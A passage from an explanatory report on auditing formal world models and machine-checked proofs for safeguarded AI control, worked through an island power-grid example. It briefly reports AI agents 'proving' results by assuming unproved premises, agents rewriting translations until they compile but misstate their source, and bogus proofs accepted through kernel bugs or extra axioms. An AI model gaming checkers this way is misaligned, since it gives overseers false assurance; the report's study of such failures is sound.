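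One of the 34 was in the 2004 repair. According to 网易's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, Aschbacher and Smith had stated that two quantities were always equal. The AI agents found a group for which one of them was 1, not 2 as the equation required. Replacing the equation with an inequality made the statement true, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

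The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. To define an unbalanced group $G$, let $O(G)$ be the largest normal subgroup of $G$ with an odd number of elements. (A normal subgroup is a smaller group inside $G$, of the kind by which mathematicians can divide it.) Let $t$ be any element other than the identity that cancels itself when applied twice, and let $C_G(t)$ contain the elements that commute with it, meaning that the order in which one applies them makes no difference. Then $G$ is unbalanced if, for some such $t$,

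$$O(C_G(t)) \not\subseteq O(G)$$

The unbalanced group theorem lists the forms that unbalanced groups can take, and mathematicians need it to show that the classification of finite simple groups has left nothing out. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but Walter's proof depended on a false assertion.

Walter had assumed that a certain operation, applied to any group in a particular family, always produced another member of the family. The agents tried it on a group called PSL₂(49) and got PSL₂(7), which is outside the family. Specialists had missed this exception for forty years, although PSL₂(7) is well known. It has 168 elements and is the second-smallest simple group in which the order of multiplication matters.

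To repair the proof, Axiom's team turned to Lyons and Solomon, two of the experts who had spent decades on the rewritten version. Together they proved a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", using a theory Solomon developed in 1976, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

Errors like these could occur in any module. Walter applied a claim outside its range of validity, as a modeller would if she used the cube law in a storm. Aschbacher and Smith had a wrong value, and other authors had left out conditions. A formal language helps with all of these because modellers have to write down every condition. But although the agents could refute Walter's claim by calculation alone, they can't find out that way whether the island's blades freeze.

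The agents also made mistakes. As 网易 describes it, some of them proved the equivalent of "this bridge can carry a heavy truck" by first assuming that its piers were strong enough. Lean accepted these proofs because the conclusions followed from the assumptions. Axiom's staff then had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on assumptions nobody had proved. An auditor of a world model would likewise have to watch for laws that are true only because the modeller added a convenient condition.

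Reassuringly, the theorem survived all of these errors. Mathematicians could find another proof because the theorem was true all along, but a claim in a world model might be false. If demand on the island can reach 75, no argument can correctly establish a limit of 60.

### CovidSim and the parameters that matter

CovidSim, the epidemic model from Imperial College, is closer to a module of a world model, since it describes people and a disease. After critics attacked its code, an independent reproduction confirmed that the program gave the reported results. That check was important, but it didn't test the model's assumptions, because a program with a false assumption will give the same false result to everyone who runs it.

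A later sensitivity study addressed the science in CovidSim by varying the model's inputs and measuring how much its output changed. A few of the model's many parameters largely determined its results. Reviewers who knew which ones could have spent most of their time checking the evidence for them.

The original calculation for the island's battery over three windless hours shows how this works:

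$$40 + 3\,(50 - 60) = 10$$

If the starting charge is 10% lower, the battery still holds 6 at the end. But it runs out if the gas turbine's limit is 10% lower or if demand is 10% higher. The reviewer should therefore examine the turbine and demand limits first.

She should also vary the inputs together. A 3% error in any one of the three leaves at least 4.6 in the battery. If all three are wrong by 3% in the unfavourable direction, the result is

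$$38.8 + 3\,(48.5 - 61.8) = -1.1$$

and the island has a blackout. Three experts who each checked one figure to within 3% could all have said, correctly, that their error was harmless.

Checking only the most influential parameters could save a lot of time on a large model. Suppose the model has 100,000 parameters and an expert needs a day to trace each one to its evidence. Checking them all would take about 450 years of full-time work, but checking the 1,000 most influential would take four and a half years.

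However, a poor choice of ranges can make the result misleading. If the modeller is sure that demand peaks between 59 and 61, varying it within those limits leaves between 7 and 13 in the battery, and the most dangerous number in the model looks unimportant. Somebody who did not build the module should set the ranges. The calculation also has to measure effects on the property that people want to prove, because a parameter with little effect on the average evening may determine what happens on the worst one. A sensitivity study also cannot rank a cause that the model leaves out.

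### Replication, prediction and rivals

Besides reading a scientific paper, other groups repeat the work, test its predictions on new data and try to prove it wrong. People could run some of these checks on a world model before anyone uses it.

Rebuilding a module from the same literature now takes little effort. Axiom and a group led from Tsinghua University both worked on the classification in 2026. By August, the Tsinghua group had formalised four of the classification's main theorems in 994,000 lines, as 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. The group worked directly from 15 books and papers, and its system paused for human input when it reached something doubtful. The work exposed conflicting definitions in two classic sources, along with wrong symbols and subscripts that human readers tend to correct without noticing.

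A project could have two separate teams of agents build the wind module and then compare the results. Differences would point reviewers to errors and unstated choices. But if both teams took the demand limit from the same old records, both would write 60. To replicate that figure properly, somebody has to install meters and measure demand again.

Prediction is a stronger test because the modeller can't see the outcomes in advance. The project would freeze one version of the module, record its forecasts and later compare them with what happened. Suppose the module forecasts a range for each hour's demand, and the range is meant to contain actual demand 95% of the time. Over 90 days, or 2,160 hours, demand should fall outside the range in about 108 hours. If it falls outside in 400, the module is overconfident, and reviewers can say so without knowing the cause.

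This works well for demand and wind, which produce new data every hour, but less well for the effects of the AI controller itself. Once the controller starts to change electricity prices, islanders may charge their cars at different times, and records from before it was installed are of little use in predicting that change. The operator could try the controller in one village first, with the old one ready to take over, but no such trial is possible for a system whose first serious action might cause a catastrophe.

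Rival groups are useful because they have a reason to look for errors. The project could pay a second team only for the errors it finds in the first team's module, and that team might think of something the first team missed, such as ice on the blades. The project can arrange this for any module before deployment if the field has enough experts to form two teams.

### Disasters that leave no data

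Even so, data can separate two rival theories only if they predict noticeably different things. Suppose one model of the island says that demand will pass its limit on 1% of cold evenings, and another says 10%. After 30 cold evenings without such an event, the ratio between the probabilities that the two models gave to what happened is

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^{30} \approx 17$$

The evidence favours the first model by 17 to 1, and one winter was enough to collect it.

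Now suppose that the two models disagree about a flood that would destroy the power station. One gives it a chance of one in a thousand each year, and the other one in a hundred. After 30 years without a flood, the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.999}{0.99}\right)^{30} \approx 1.3$$

That is almost no evidence. Although the models differ by a factor of ten on the question that matters most, the islanders would have to wait about 330 years without a flood for the ratio to reach 20.

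Experts can still learn something about such events from the records of many similar islands. A group of 100 islands provides 100 years of experience every year, as long as the islands really are alike and one storm does not hit them all. Experts can also study near misses, such as a flood that stopped half a metre below the generators.

They can also calculate the probability from its parts. Suppose one evening in 20 is windless and the gas turbine fails on one evening in 500. If the two are independent, both happen on one evening in 10,000. But very cold, still weather might freeze the fuel line, so that the turbine fails on one windless evening in 50. Then both happen on one evening in 1,000, or about once every three years. If the expert wrongly assumed independence, her estimate would be ten times too low, and the separate records of wind and turbine failures would not show the error.

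It is often better to use a physical limit than to estimate a probability. An expert can check the island's limit on car charging by counting chargers, even if there is no record of an evening when everyone charged at once. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of over-approximation for human behaviour, and it also suits rare disasters because it doesn't require records of past ones. However, the operator must then prepare for evenings that may never come. The method also needs a physical limit that somebody can establish, and there may be none for a new disease or for the response of a whole economy.

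### Competing models in the Gaia Network

The proposed Gaia Network would have models compete on how well they predict. Its designers support the aims of davidad's plan but doubt that one large, formal effort can achieve them. In their network, which they compare to the Web, farmers, companies, scientists and public agencies would each maintain models of what they know best, and software would connect the models through a shared protocol. Several models could cover the same subject, and users would choose whichever predicted best for them.

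On the island, the grid company and the university might publish rival models of demand. Each model would use Bayesian methods to update its estimates from meter readings, then share the results with related models, such as the one for the port. davidad's plan separates the people and systems that build the world model from those that act on it. In the Gaia Network, by contrast, one agent would observe, model and recommend actions for the same piece of the world, so it would be tested continually against reality.

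The designers expect the network to become more accurate over time. New observations would expose bad models, users would give those models less weight, and people could use a permanent record of all contributions to undo mistakes. The designers also argue that exposure to many bad models would make the network better at rejecting them, as exposure to germs strengthens an immune system.

Digital Gaia, a company, built a prototype in the first half of 2023 for farming and conservation projects in Colombia. Each agent modelled one piece of land. A language model helped turn expert input and field reports into a program, which then used satellite images and the projects' own reports to estimate the land's health and predict how it would change. The company says the pilot users wanted a finished product. But it had not fully built the trust models meant to filter out bad contributions, or the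 system for pricing knowledge, so the prototype did not test the argument about bad models.

A reader of the proposal could not think of a concrete problem that users could solve only with the network. One of the designers conceded that the network would offer little or no advantage while it contained only a few models. He preferred to let separate companies build useful models first and agree on a protocol when they had something to exchange.

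For everyday quantities, the competition could help an audit a great deal, because an expert who has to approve the demand module would know how it had performed against its rivals over several years. The audit would still need a fixed, formal version of the module, which the Gaia Network does not require its members to write. A world model project could take a copy of the most successful module, have modellers formalise it, and review the result.

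For the flood, competition could make matters worse. Until the flood comes, a model that gives it no chance will predict slightly better than one that gives it a 1-in-100 chance each year. After 30 dry years its advantage is about 1.35 to 1, so users who choose the model with the best record will choose the one that gives the flood no chance. Bayesian updating does not correct this afterwards because, as the designers acknowledge, it can never raise a probability that starts at zero. Before the project accepts any module from such a competition, someone should therefore search the module for events with a probability of zero and ask an expert whether each one is impossible.

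## What machine-checked proofs let people leave unread

Only an expert can judge whether a flood is possible, but a computer can check whether a conclusion follows from her answer. If an AI system writes its reasoning as a formal proof, a small program can check every step, so nobody has to read the proof. People can then spend their time on the assumptions the program doesn't check.

### A certificate for the island

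Take the island as it was before the electric cars, with 40 megawatt-hours in the battery, at most 50 an hour from the gas turbine and demand of at most 60. An AI system looks for a proof that the battery will last three hours. It may search for days, by methods nobody understands, and then hand over a single formula, a floor for the battery's charge after $t$ hours:

$$b(t) = 40 - 10t$$

The checker confirms three things:

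$$s_0 \ge b(0) \qquad\quad s_t \ge b(t) \Rightarrow s_{t+1} \ge b(t+1) \qquad\quad b(3) > 0$$

The battery starts at or above the floor. If it is at or above the floor in one hour, it will be in the next, because the floor drops by 10 an hour and the battery in the model never loses more than that. After three hours the floor is at 10, so the battery still holds some charge. This is true regardless of how the AI system found the formula or whether it was trying to deceive anyone. If it had proposed a floor of $40 - 5t$, the second check would have failed.

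Ammann wants certificates of this kind for much harder cases, such as a neural network that controls a power grid. The certificate itself may then be a trained neural network, but checking it still takes far less work than finding it. Ammann writes that AI does the searching "while the checker stays small and trusted".

Lean applies the same division of labour to mathematics in general. Its kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules.

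But the island's checker took the demand limit from the model without testing whether it was true. This is why Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions.

### Errors in the checker

A checker can contain errors too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it because of a programming error in the kernel. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that an outdated copy of a second, independently written checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated error.

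In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worthwhile and says he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. In the days after the Collatz episode, however, an AI-assisted search found more errors in Lean's kernel, and de Moura reports that the second checker caught all of them. Because those errors came from a deliberate search, they don't fully resolve Paulson's doubt, but they are a good reason to run both programs and keep them up to date.

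Since October, Lean has also come with con-leche, a checker that has itself been proved correct. The AI model Claude wrote the program and the proof under close human supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, but people still have to trust the set theory it assumes and the software that turns con-leche into a running program. To reduce the risk from that software, Lean's developers added a version of con-leche in another programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both. Con-leche's developer reports in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that mathematicians used it to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit an error in Lean without being asked to.

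A world model project could use the same checkers and would benefit whenever mathematicians and security researchers try to break them. But nobody outside the project would test its figure for the island's demand this way.

### An operating system with a proof

Software engineers have relied on machine-checked proofs the longest. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues described seL4, the small core of an operating system, and a proof that its code meets its specification. They wrote the proof in Isabelle, a proof assistant older than Lean. Because Isabelle checked the proof, people had to check few of the lines themselves.

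| Part of seL4 in 2009 | Lines | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | 200,000 | Isabelle |
| Main program, in C | 8,700 | The proof |
| Top-level specification | 4,900 | People |
| Start-up code | 1,200 | People |
| Assembly code | 600 | People |

The last three rows add up to 6,700 lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read them in 34 hours, but the proof alone would take 1,000 hours. Work on the proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that testing had found.

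Besides trusting the start-up and assembly code, the team assumed that the compiler translates C correctly and that the hardware works as its makers describe. In 2013 Thomas Sewell and colleagues removed most of the need to trust the compiler by comparing the compiled program with the C code. Ammann cites a US defence research programme in which professional attackers failed to break systems built on seL4, including a manned helicopter.

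The hardware assumption later caused trouble. In 2018 security researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let a program work out the contents of protected memory from small differences in timing. seL4's developers had to add a defence for the affected processors. Their description of the hardware had left out timing, just as the first model of the island left out power lines, so the proof did not cover the flaw even though every step was correct.

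In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified programs to the network, the disk and other software. Three were in the specifications. Two were in the verification tools, and one of these could make a tool report success after the underlying prover had crashed. The researchers found no errors in the parts that the proofs covered.

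One of the proofs, for example, assumed that a message never arrives twice, but the code that handled the network let duplicates through. On the island, the corresponding code turns meter readings into the controller's inputs. If a meter reports kilowatts and the controller expects megawatts, a correct proof about the controller won't prevent a blackout. An audit therefore has to include this code, which may not be part of the world model.

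### What remains to read in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude agents wrote in August 2026 is a more extreme case than seL4. Having two people read each of its 13 million lines, at 200 lines an hour, would take 130 reviewer-years. Anthropic reports that the only mathematics people wrote for it was the one-line statement of the goal.

A person still has to read that line, and Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how one line can go wrong. Its example reads, in ordinary notation:

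$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N} \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

This statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers $\mathbb{N}$ include 0. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the statement, because a statement only has to be well-formed to compile, but Lean would reject any attempted proof of it.

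The post gives four questions to ask about any result checked in Lean: whether the formal statement matches what people say about it, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only accepted axioms, and whether a second checker agrees. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies them to the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six checkers accepted all 26 files, although two of the files no longer compiled under the current version of Lean. The largest problem was that thirteen English statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

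In the Fermat case, all four answers are good. Anthropic used a program called a comparator to confirm that the statement matched the one in mathlib, which people had written and reviewed. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Reading the list of axioms is essential because Lean can mark a bogus proof as correct. The security company Trail of Bits produced such a proof of the same theorem, and its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) points out that a fourth axiom on the list revealed the problem.

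Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads another project to formalise the theorem, compiled Anthropic's code and ran the comparator himself. He confirms in Xena Project's *FLT* (2026) that the proof checks out. His own computer had run out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Outsiders who want to check a proof about a large world model may need similar help, and those who can't get it will have to trust someone else's check.

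Most theorems need more reading than Fermat's because their statements use more definitions. The statement of the classification of the finite simple groups draws on 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, and reading them at 200 lines an hour would take 28 hours. As of November, the Xena Project had not found anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. The best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's agents proved it. If they had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably have been missing from the list, and the theorem would have been false.

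### How often formal statements are wrong

A misstated theorem is more dangerous when it is true but weaker than people think, because it can then be proved. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena Project found that in about 38 of these 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily have been misled.

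Several groups have measured how often a formal statement fails to match its source. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced 198 translations that compiled. Two AI judges rejected 67 of them, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 were wrong, so at least 27% of the compiled translations misstated the textbook.

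Newer models do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same 227 statements, and a judge rejected 54 of the 454 translations. A closer review found only four real errors, less than 1% of the total. AI models did that review, including Opus 5.5, so it was partly checking its own work. The judge may also have accepted some translations that contain errors.

Human experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing formal versions of 50 recent theorems by hand, then reviewed each one in depth. A later AI audit found mistakes in 11 of them, or 22%. The audit also found seven papers whose published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. FormalConjectures, a larger collection of 3,604 statements, has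 needed 511 corrections, about one for every seven statements.

These rates depend on how hard the statements are, so the 22% doesn't mean experts are worse than the latest AI models at the same task. Textbooks also define their terms carefully, while Browning and colleagues noticed that research papers often leave conventions unstated, such as which of several meanings of "solution" applies to an equation. Papers in ecology or economics may leave out more. Even if agents misstate only 1% of the claims they take from scientific papers, a model with 100,000 such claims would contain 1,000 misstatements.

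Feedback from the checker can increase the number of translations that compile but have the wrong meaning. When Zhang and colleagues let their agent revise its translations in response to Lean's error messages, many more compiled, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test of meaning. If an agent keeps rewriting a module until a program accepts it, the module may likewise stop matching its source.

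A recent case supports davidad's warning that a written explanation can't replace the formal text. In 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, and released a written version and a Lean version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the two do not correspond. Lean checked only the formal version, so a mathematician who studies the written one is reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

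### When most of the text is premise

Machine-checked proofs help people audit a world model less than the mathematical cases suggest. The Fermat proof starts from three axioms that mathematicians already accept, and nearly everything else in it is reasoning.

Most of a world model's text consists of premises. A proof about the island assumes the battery equation, the turbine's limit and the demand limit, which mathematics can't establish. People can leave the safety proof for a 20-million-line model unread, however long it is, but that doesn't shorten the model. Some of the model's lines may follow from others, as a yearly total follows from hourly figures, and a program can check those. People need evidence about the world to check the rest.

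A successful proof about a world model is also weaker evidence that the premises are right than a successful proof in mathematics. A wrong definition would probably have made the classification of the finite simple groups impossible to prove, but a missing danger makes a safety claim easier to prove. The controller passed because the modellers forgot the electric cars. A world model also has no trusted reference version for a comparator to check it against, whereas Fermat's theorem has mathlib's statement.

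In the extreme case, the model contradicts itself. If one module sets night-time demand at 20 or more and another sets it at 15 or less, no night satisfies both, and a prover can derive any conclusion about the night, including that the island is safe. The project can guard against this by checking the premises against a real day's measurements. If the measurements satisfy every premise, the premises are at least consistent. Otherwise, at least one premise is wrong.

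People can't leave the premises unread, but the project can reduce how many a given proof needs.

### Auditing only what a proof uses

A formal proof records which earlier results each step relies on, so a program can trace the conclusion back to its premises. Suppose that the island model has six:

| Premise | Used in the battery proof |
|---|---|
| The battery equation | Yes |
| The gas turbine supplies at most 50 | Yes |
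| Demand is at most 60 | Yes |
| Wind output is never negative | Yes |
| Turbine output grows with the cube of wind speed | No |
| Islanders use less power when the price rises | No |

The proof uses the two limits and the fact about wind to show that the battery loses at most 10 an hour. It then uses the battery equation and the starting charge to show that the battery lasts three hours. Nobody needs to check the cube law for this proof, because the proof holds even without wind.

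If a proof used only 1% of a 20-million-line model, two people could read the relevant 200,000 lines in two reviewer-years, instead of the 200 needed for the whole model. It is unknown how much reading would be saved with real proofs. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them, so tracing which theorems it uses would have reduced the number to read by less than 3%. But the agents proved those theorems for that one purpose, whereas a world model would serve many plans, each of which might need only a small part of it.

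The trace belongs to a particular proof, and another proof of the same claim may use different premises. Artificial Wasteland found a one-line theorem for which one version of Lean listed two axioms and the next version listed three. Nobody had changed the file, but the newer version had found a different proof. A world model project could restrict its AI provers to premises that people have already audited. If the provers failed, the auditors could next read whichever other premises the provers needed.

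The trace doesn't show facts that a proof should have used but didn't. Suppose the grid module still has the old demand limit of 60, while a transport module that the proof doesn't use lists 2,000 cars with chargers. Auditors who read only the four premises in the trace would miss the cars. Reviewers of the whole model therefore have to read beyond the trace, especially modules that describe the same things as the premises.

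### Replacing a detailed module with a coarse one

The project can also replace a detailed module with an over-approximation, which has fewer claims to check. Dalrymple and colleagues give the condition under which the replacement is safe. Let $X$ be the set of states in the detailed model and $A$ the set of states in the coarse one. For each detailed state, $f$ gives the probabilities of the next one, and $g$ does the same for coarse states. The relation $a$ links each detailed state to the coarse states that describe it. The coarse model is a sound abstraction if

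$$f \mathbin{;} a \;\preceq\; a \mathbin{;} g$$

The semicolon means "followed by", and $\preceq$ means that the left side stays within what the right side allows. On the left, the detailed model takes a step and the result is then put into coarse terms. On the right, the translation comes first and the coarse model takes the step. Whatever can happen on the left must also be possible on the right. If the models list only which states can come next, without probabilities, the condition for every detailed state $x$ is

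$$a(f(x)) \subseteq g(a(x))$$

Suppose the coarse model records the battery's charge only as a band, such as 0 to 10 or 10 to 20. Its one rule is that the charge can fall by at most one band an hour. In the detailed model, a battery that holds 42 may hold anything from 32 upwards an hour later, which puts it in the 30 to 40 band or a higher one. In the coarse model, it starts in the 40 to 50 band and may fall to the one below, so the rule allows all of these outcomes. If the rule were that the charge never leaves its band, a fall from 42 to 37 would violate the condition.

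The coarse model is enough for the proof. A battery that starts at 40 can fall by at most three bands in three hours, which leaves it with at least 10.

Whether this saves any reading depends on how people justify the coarse model. Suppose a long module describes the appliances and habits of every household, and a program proves from it that household demand never exceeds 60. The limit is then only as reliable as the module, so somebody still has to audit the module. But if an engineer can check the limit directly, for instance from the rating of the cables that supply the houses, nobody has to read the module for this proof, and an error in the module doesn't affect the proof. The project can still use the module as a test, because if it ever produces a demand above 60, either the module or the limit is wrong.

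### Leaving behaviour and theories open

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using nondeterminism to model human behaviour, which gives a coarse model of this kind. Each person has a set of possible behaviours, some of which may involve chance, and the verifier has to establish safety for every combination of people's behaviours.

A proof can cover a huge number of combinations without checking each one. If each of 2,000 car owners may or may not charge in a given hour, there are $2^{2000}$ possibilities, a number with 603 digits. But charging one more car never leaves more energy in the battery that supplies the cars, so a proof for the case where everyone charges covers all the others, and the auditor only has to count the chargers.

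Scientific disagreements can stay open in a similar way. davidad's rule that a plan must pass under the least favourable theory means that, for a set $\mathcal{M}$ of rival models and a specification $\varphi$,

$$M \models \varphi \quad \text{for every } M \in \mathcal{M}$$

Suppose three formulas for how turbines slow the wind behind them predict that the wind farm will supply at least 9, 7 and 6 megawatt-hours, respectively, in a certain hour. A plan that passes under all three can rely on only 6. The reviewers then only have to agree that the true output will be at least 6, which is easier than deciding which formula is right.

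However, each rival theory adds text, and the combinations multiply. With ten disputes and three theories for each, a proof has to cover $3^{10}$, or 59,049, versions of the model. Sometimes one theory is the worst for every plan, and the verifier can ignore the others. But often the worst theory depends on the plan, for example when one theory makes a full battery more dangerous and another makes an empty battery more dangerous.

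### When the model allows too much

A model that rules out fewer outcomes is more likely to be true, but fewer plans are provably safe in it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a more abstract model may make less accurate predictions. In the battery example, suppose the bands are 25 wide instead of 10. A battery with 40 starts in the band from 25 to 50. After an hour it may be in the band from 0 to 25, where the coarse model does not distinguish a charge of 24 from a charge of 2. The coarse model therefore allows the battery to run empty in the second hour. The detailed model shows that the battery still holds at least 20 at that point, but no proof based on the wide bands can establish this.

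Safe plans can also become more expensive. If all the cars may charge at once, demand can reach 75 and the battery can lose 25 an hour. To last three hours, it needs a starting charge of more than 75, compared with more than 30 before the cars. If the islanders never charge more than half of the cars at once, they are paying for capacity they will not use.

At worst, a model allows so many events that nobody can prove any controller safe in it. Suppose the modellers put no limits on people's behaviour, so that somebody may drive a lorry into the main transformer at any time. The model is true, since this could happen, but it allows a blackout under every plan because no setting of the gas turbine can prevent one.

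Engineers usually respond by adding detail only where a proof fails. Edmund Clarke and colleagues described an automatic version of this in 2000. When the verifier finds a sequence of events that leads to harm in the coarse model, a program checks whether the detailed model allows it too. If not, the program adds detail to the coarse model at that point and tries the proof again. In the battery's case, the program would find that the charge can't fall from 40 to empty in two hours, and would split the wide band.

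This works without people only if the project has a detailed model that it trusts. Whether all the cars might charge on the same evening is a factual question about the island. If the verifier reports such an evening, an AI modeller might propose a rule that at most half of the cars charge together. That rule would be a new premise, so reviewers should ask for evidence, as they would for a tighter guarantee in an interface contract.

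The lorry may require a different specification, such as Ammann's example of limiting the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The operator would then have to prove only that the new controller adds little to the island's existing risk of a blackout. The lorry would not undermine this proof, provided that its driver behaves the same way under either controller. That assumption is easy to accept for a lorry driver but much harder for car owners, because a controller that changes the price of electricity also changes when they charge their cars, and an expert would have to judge by how much.

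## AI help for human reviewers

Proof checkers don't check whether a model's premises are true, so people have to, and a 20-million-line model may contain hundreds of thousands of premises. AI tools could direct a reviewer to the premises that matter and show her what they imply. But the tools may make the same mistakes as the AI systems that wrote the model, and she may come to rely on them too much to notice.

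### What the tools take in and give back

The simplest tool turns a formal statement back into plain language. Suppose two cables run to the island's hospital, and the specification contains this requirement:

$$\forall t\;\exists c:\ \text{live}(c,t)$$

Suppose a model of a hospital's power supply requires $\forall t\;\exists c:\ \text{live}(c,t)$, which means that in every hour $t$ at least one cable $c$ works. An AI tool translates this as "the hospital always has a working cable". A doctor approves, imagining one cable that never fails. But the formula also allows the supply to switch between cables every hour, perhaps with a short blackout each time. The stricter requirement the doctor imagined, $\exists c\;\forall t:\ \text{live}(c,t)$, has the same natural translation.

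To test a formula's translation into a sentence, the project can ask another AI system that hasn't seen the formula to translate the sentence back into one, then use a prover to compare the two formulas. If they don't match, either the sentence is ambiguous or one of the systems made a mistake. A match is only modest reassurance, because a reviewer such as a doctor may still read the sentence differently from both systems.

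Other tools run the model and show the reviewer sample trajectories, which are possible courses of events. She can see on a graph what three windless hours do to the battery, even if she might never work it out herself. But random samples seldom include rare events. If one evening in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 evenings has less than a 10% chance of including one, so the tool also has to search for extreme cases. Trajectories also come only from the model, so if it leaves out fallen power lines, no trajectory can show one.

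A counterexample search starts from a safety claim and looks for a situation that breaks it. The reviewer can check the result herself: two windless hours with demand at 75 take the battery from 40 to below zero. A similar search can expose hidden assumptions by loosening each premise until the proof fails. In the original island model, the battery lasts three hours only if

$$40 + 3\,(50 - d) > 0$$

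so hourly demand $d$ has to stay below about 63.3. A reviewer who thought the limit of 60 was cautious would learn that the proof leaves a margin of less than 6%. These searches can waste her time on situations that the model allows but the island does not. And if a search finds nothing, the claim may be true, or the search may have stopped too early.

A language model can also suggest causes that the formal model has no terms for. If a reviewer asked what could cut off a hospital, the language model would probably mention power lines. No program can check such suggestions for the reviewer, and a list of 200 may contain only three that matter.

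Ranking tools order the parts of the model by how much they affect the safety claim, using sensitivity studies and traces of what the proof relies on. Reviewers who check only the parts above a cut-off can miss a dangerous one that the tool ranked too low. For example, if they check the top 1,000 of 100,000 parameters, they won't read a dangerous one wrongly placed at number 5,000.

AI critics can argue for and against a patch. If an agent proposed leaving a tenth small business out of the model, one critic would argue that its demand is negligible, and the other would point out that nine have already been left out. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI debaters defend rival answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which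 quotations were real. Critics of a world model could also quote its sources, but they could not quote data that nobody has collected, such as a count of the island's cars.

### What ARIA's teams have built

The February 2025 call for proposals from Dalrymple's programme asked for several of these tools. They would help domain experts audit and edit models, and let people inspect sample trajectories alongside proven guarantees, either as a quick check or in a determined search for flaws. The programme would judge success by asking its own research teams how relevant and useful the tools were and how well they performed. Such reviews can identify tools that people dislike, but may miss a tool's tendency to make users overlook errors if they are otherwise happy with it.

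In the 2026 thesis, Ammann wants the interface to highlight the decisions people have to make and keep the rest readable enough for thorough review. Ammann also says AI agents should be able to help without people trusting them blindly, although how much they can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

HASH, a software company, leads this part of the programme, as its founder Dei Vilkinsons announced in May 2026. It is also applying the programme's methods to drug makers' supply chains. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), Vilkinsons says that a supply chain that appears to have ten steps may really have 50 steps and 20 branches, and that different users need different amounts of this detail. The level of detail matters in an audit because a reviewer may approve a simplified ten-step diagram that leaves out the faulty branch. The team has also found that much of the important knowledge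 exists only in experts' heads. HASH's chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, says that colleagues can take a while to discover that they mean different things by "model" or "specification".

HASH's most developed tool for this purpose is Petrinaut, an editor for Petri nets. According to HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026), a user describes a process in ordinary language, and an AI assistant asks about its states and events and what the user wants to measure. The assistant then draws the net and writes the code behind it. Users can run many simulations to see the range of outcomes, and can correct the diagram before approving it. On the island, a harbour master who knows no mathematics could describe how ships wait for a berth and then watch the queue grow in a storm.

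HASH's assistant reads the editor's error messages and repairs code that does not compile. Those messages don't reveal that the net has four berths when the port has three. If the user is unsure about something, the assistant guesses so that the model will run, and people can refine the guess later. This is convenient for a first draft, but an auditor needs the guess to stay marked, because a guess of 200 cars otherwise looks the same as a count of 200 cars. HASH does not report any trial testing whether users notice such errors.

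Another of the company's tools, *Brunch*, interviews a user about a rough idea and produces a structured specification with requirements and acceptance criteria. In a notice reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Brunch* (2026), its developers call the project immature and recommend it only for experiments.

### Whether people find more errors with AI

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers looked for problems in programs. Some worked with a review written by ChatGPT, and others with an idealised review that listed every important problem, to simulate a much better tool. Developers with ChatGPT's review found more minor problems than those who had no such help, but no additional serious ones. They also saved no time and felt no more confident. ChatGPT's comments drew their attention to particular places in the code.

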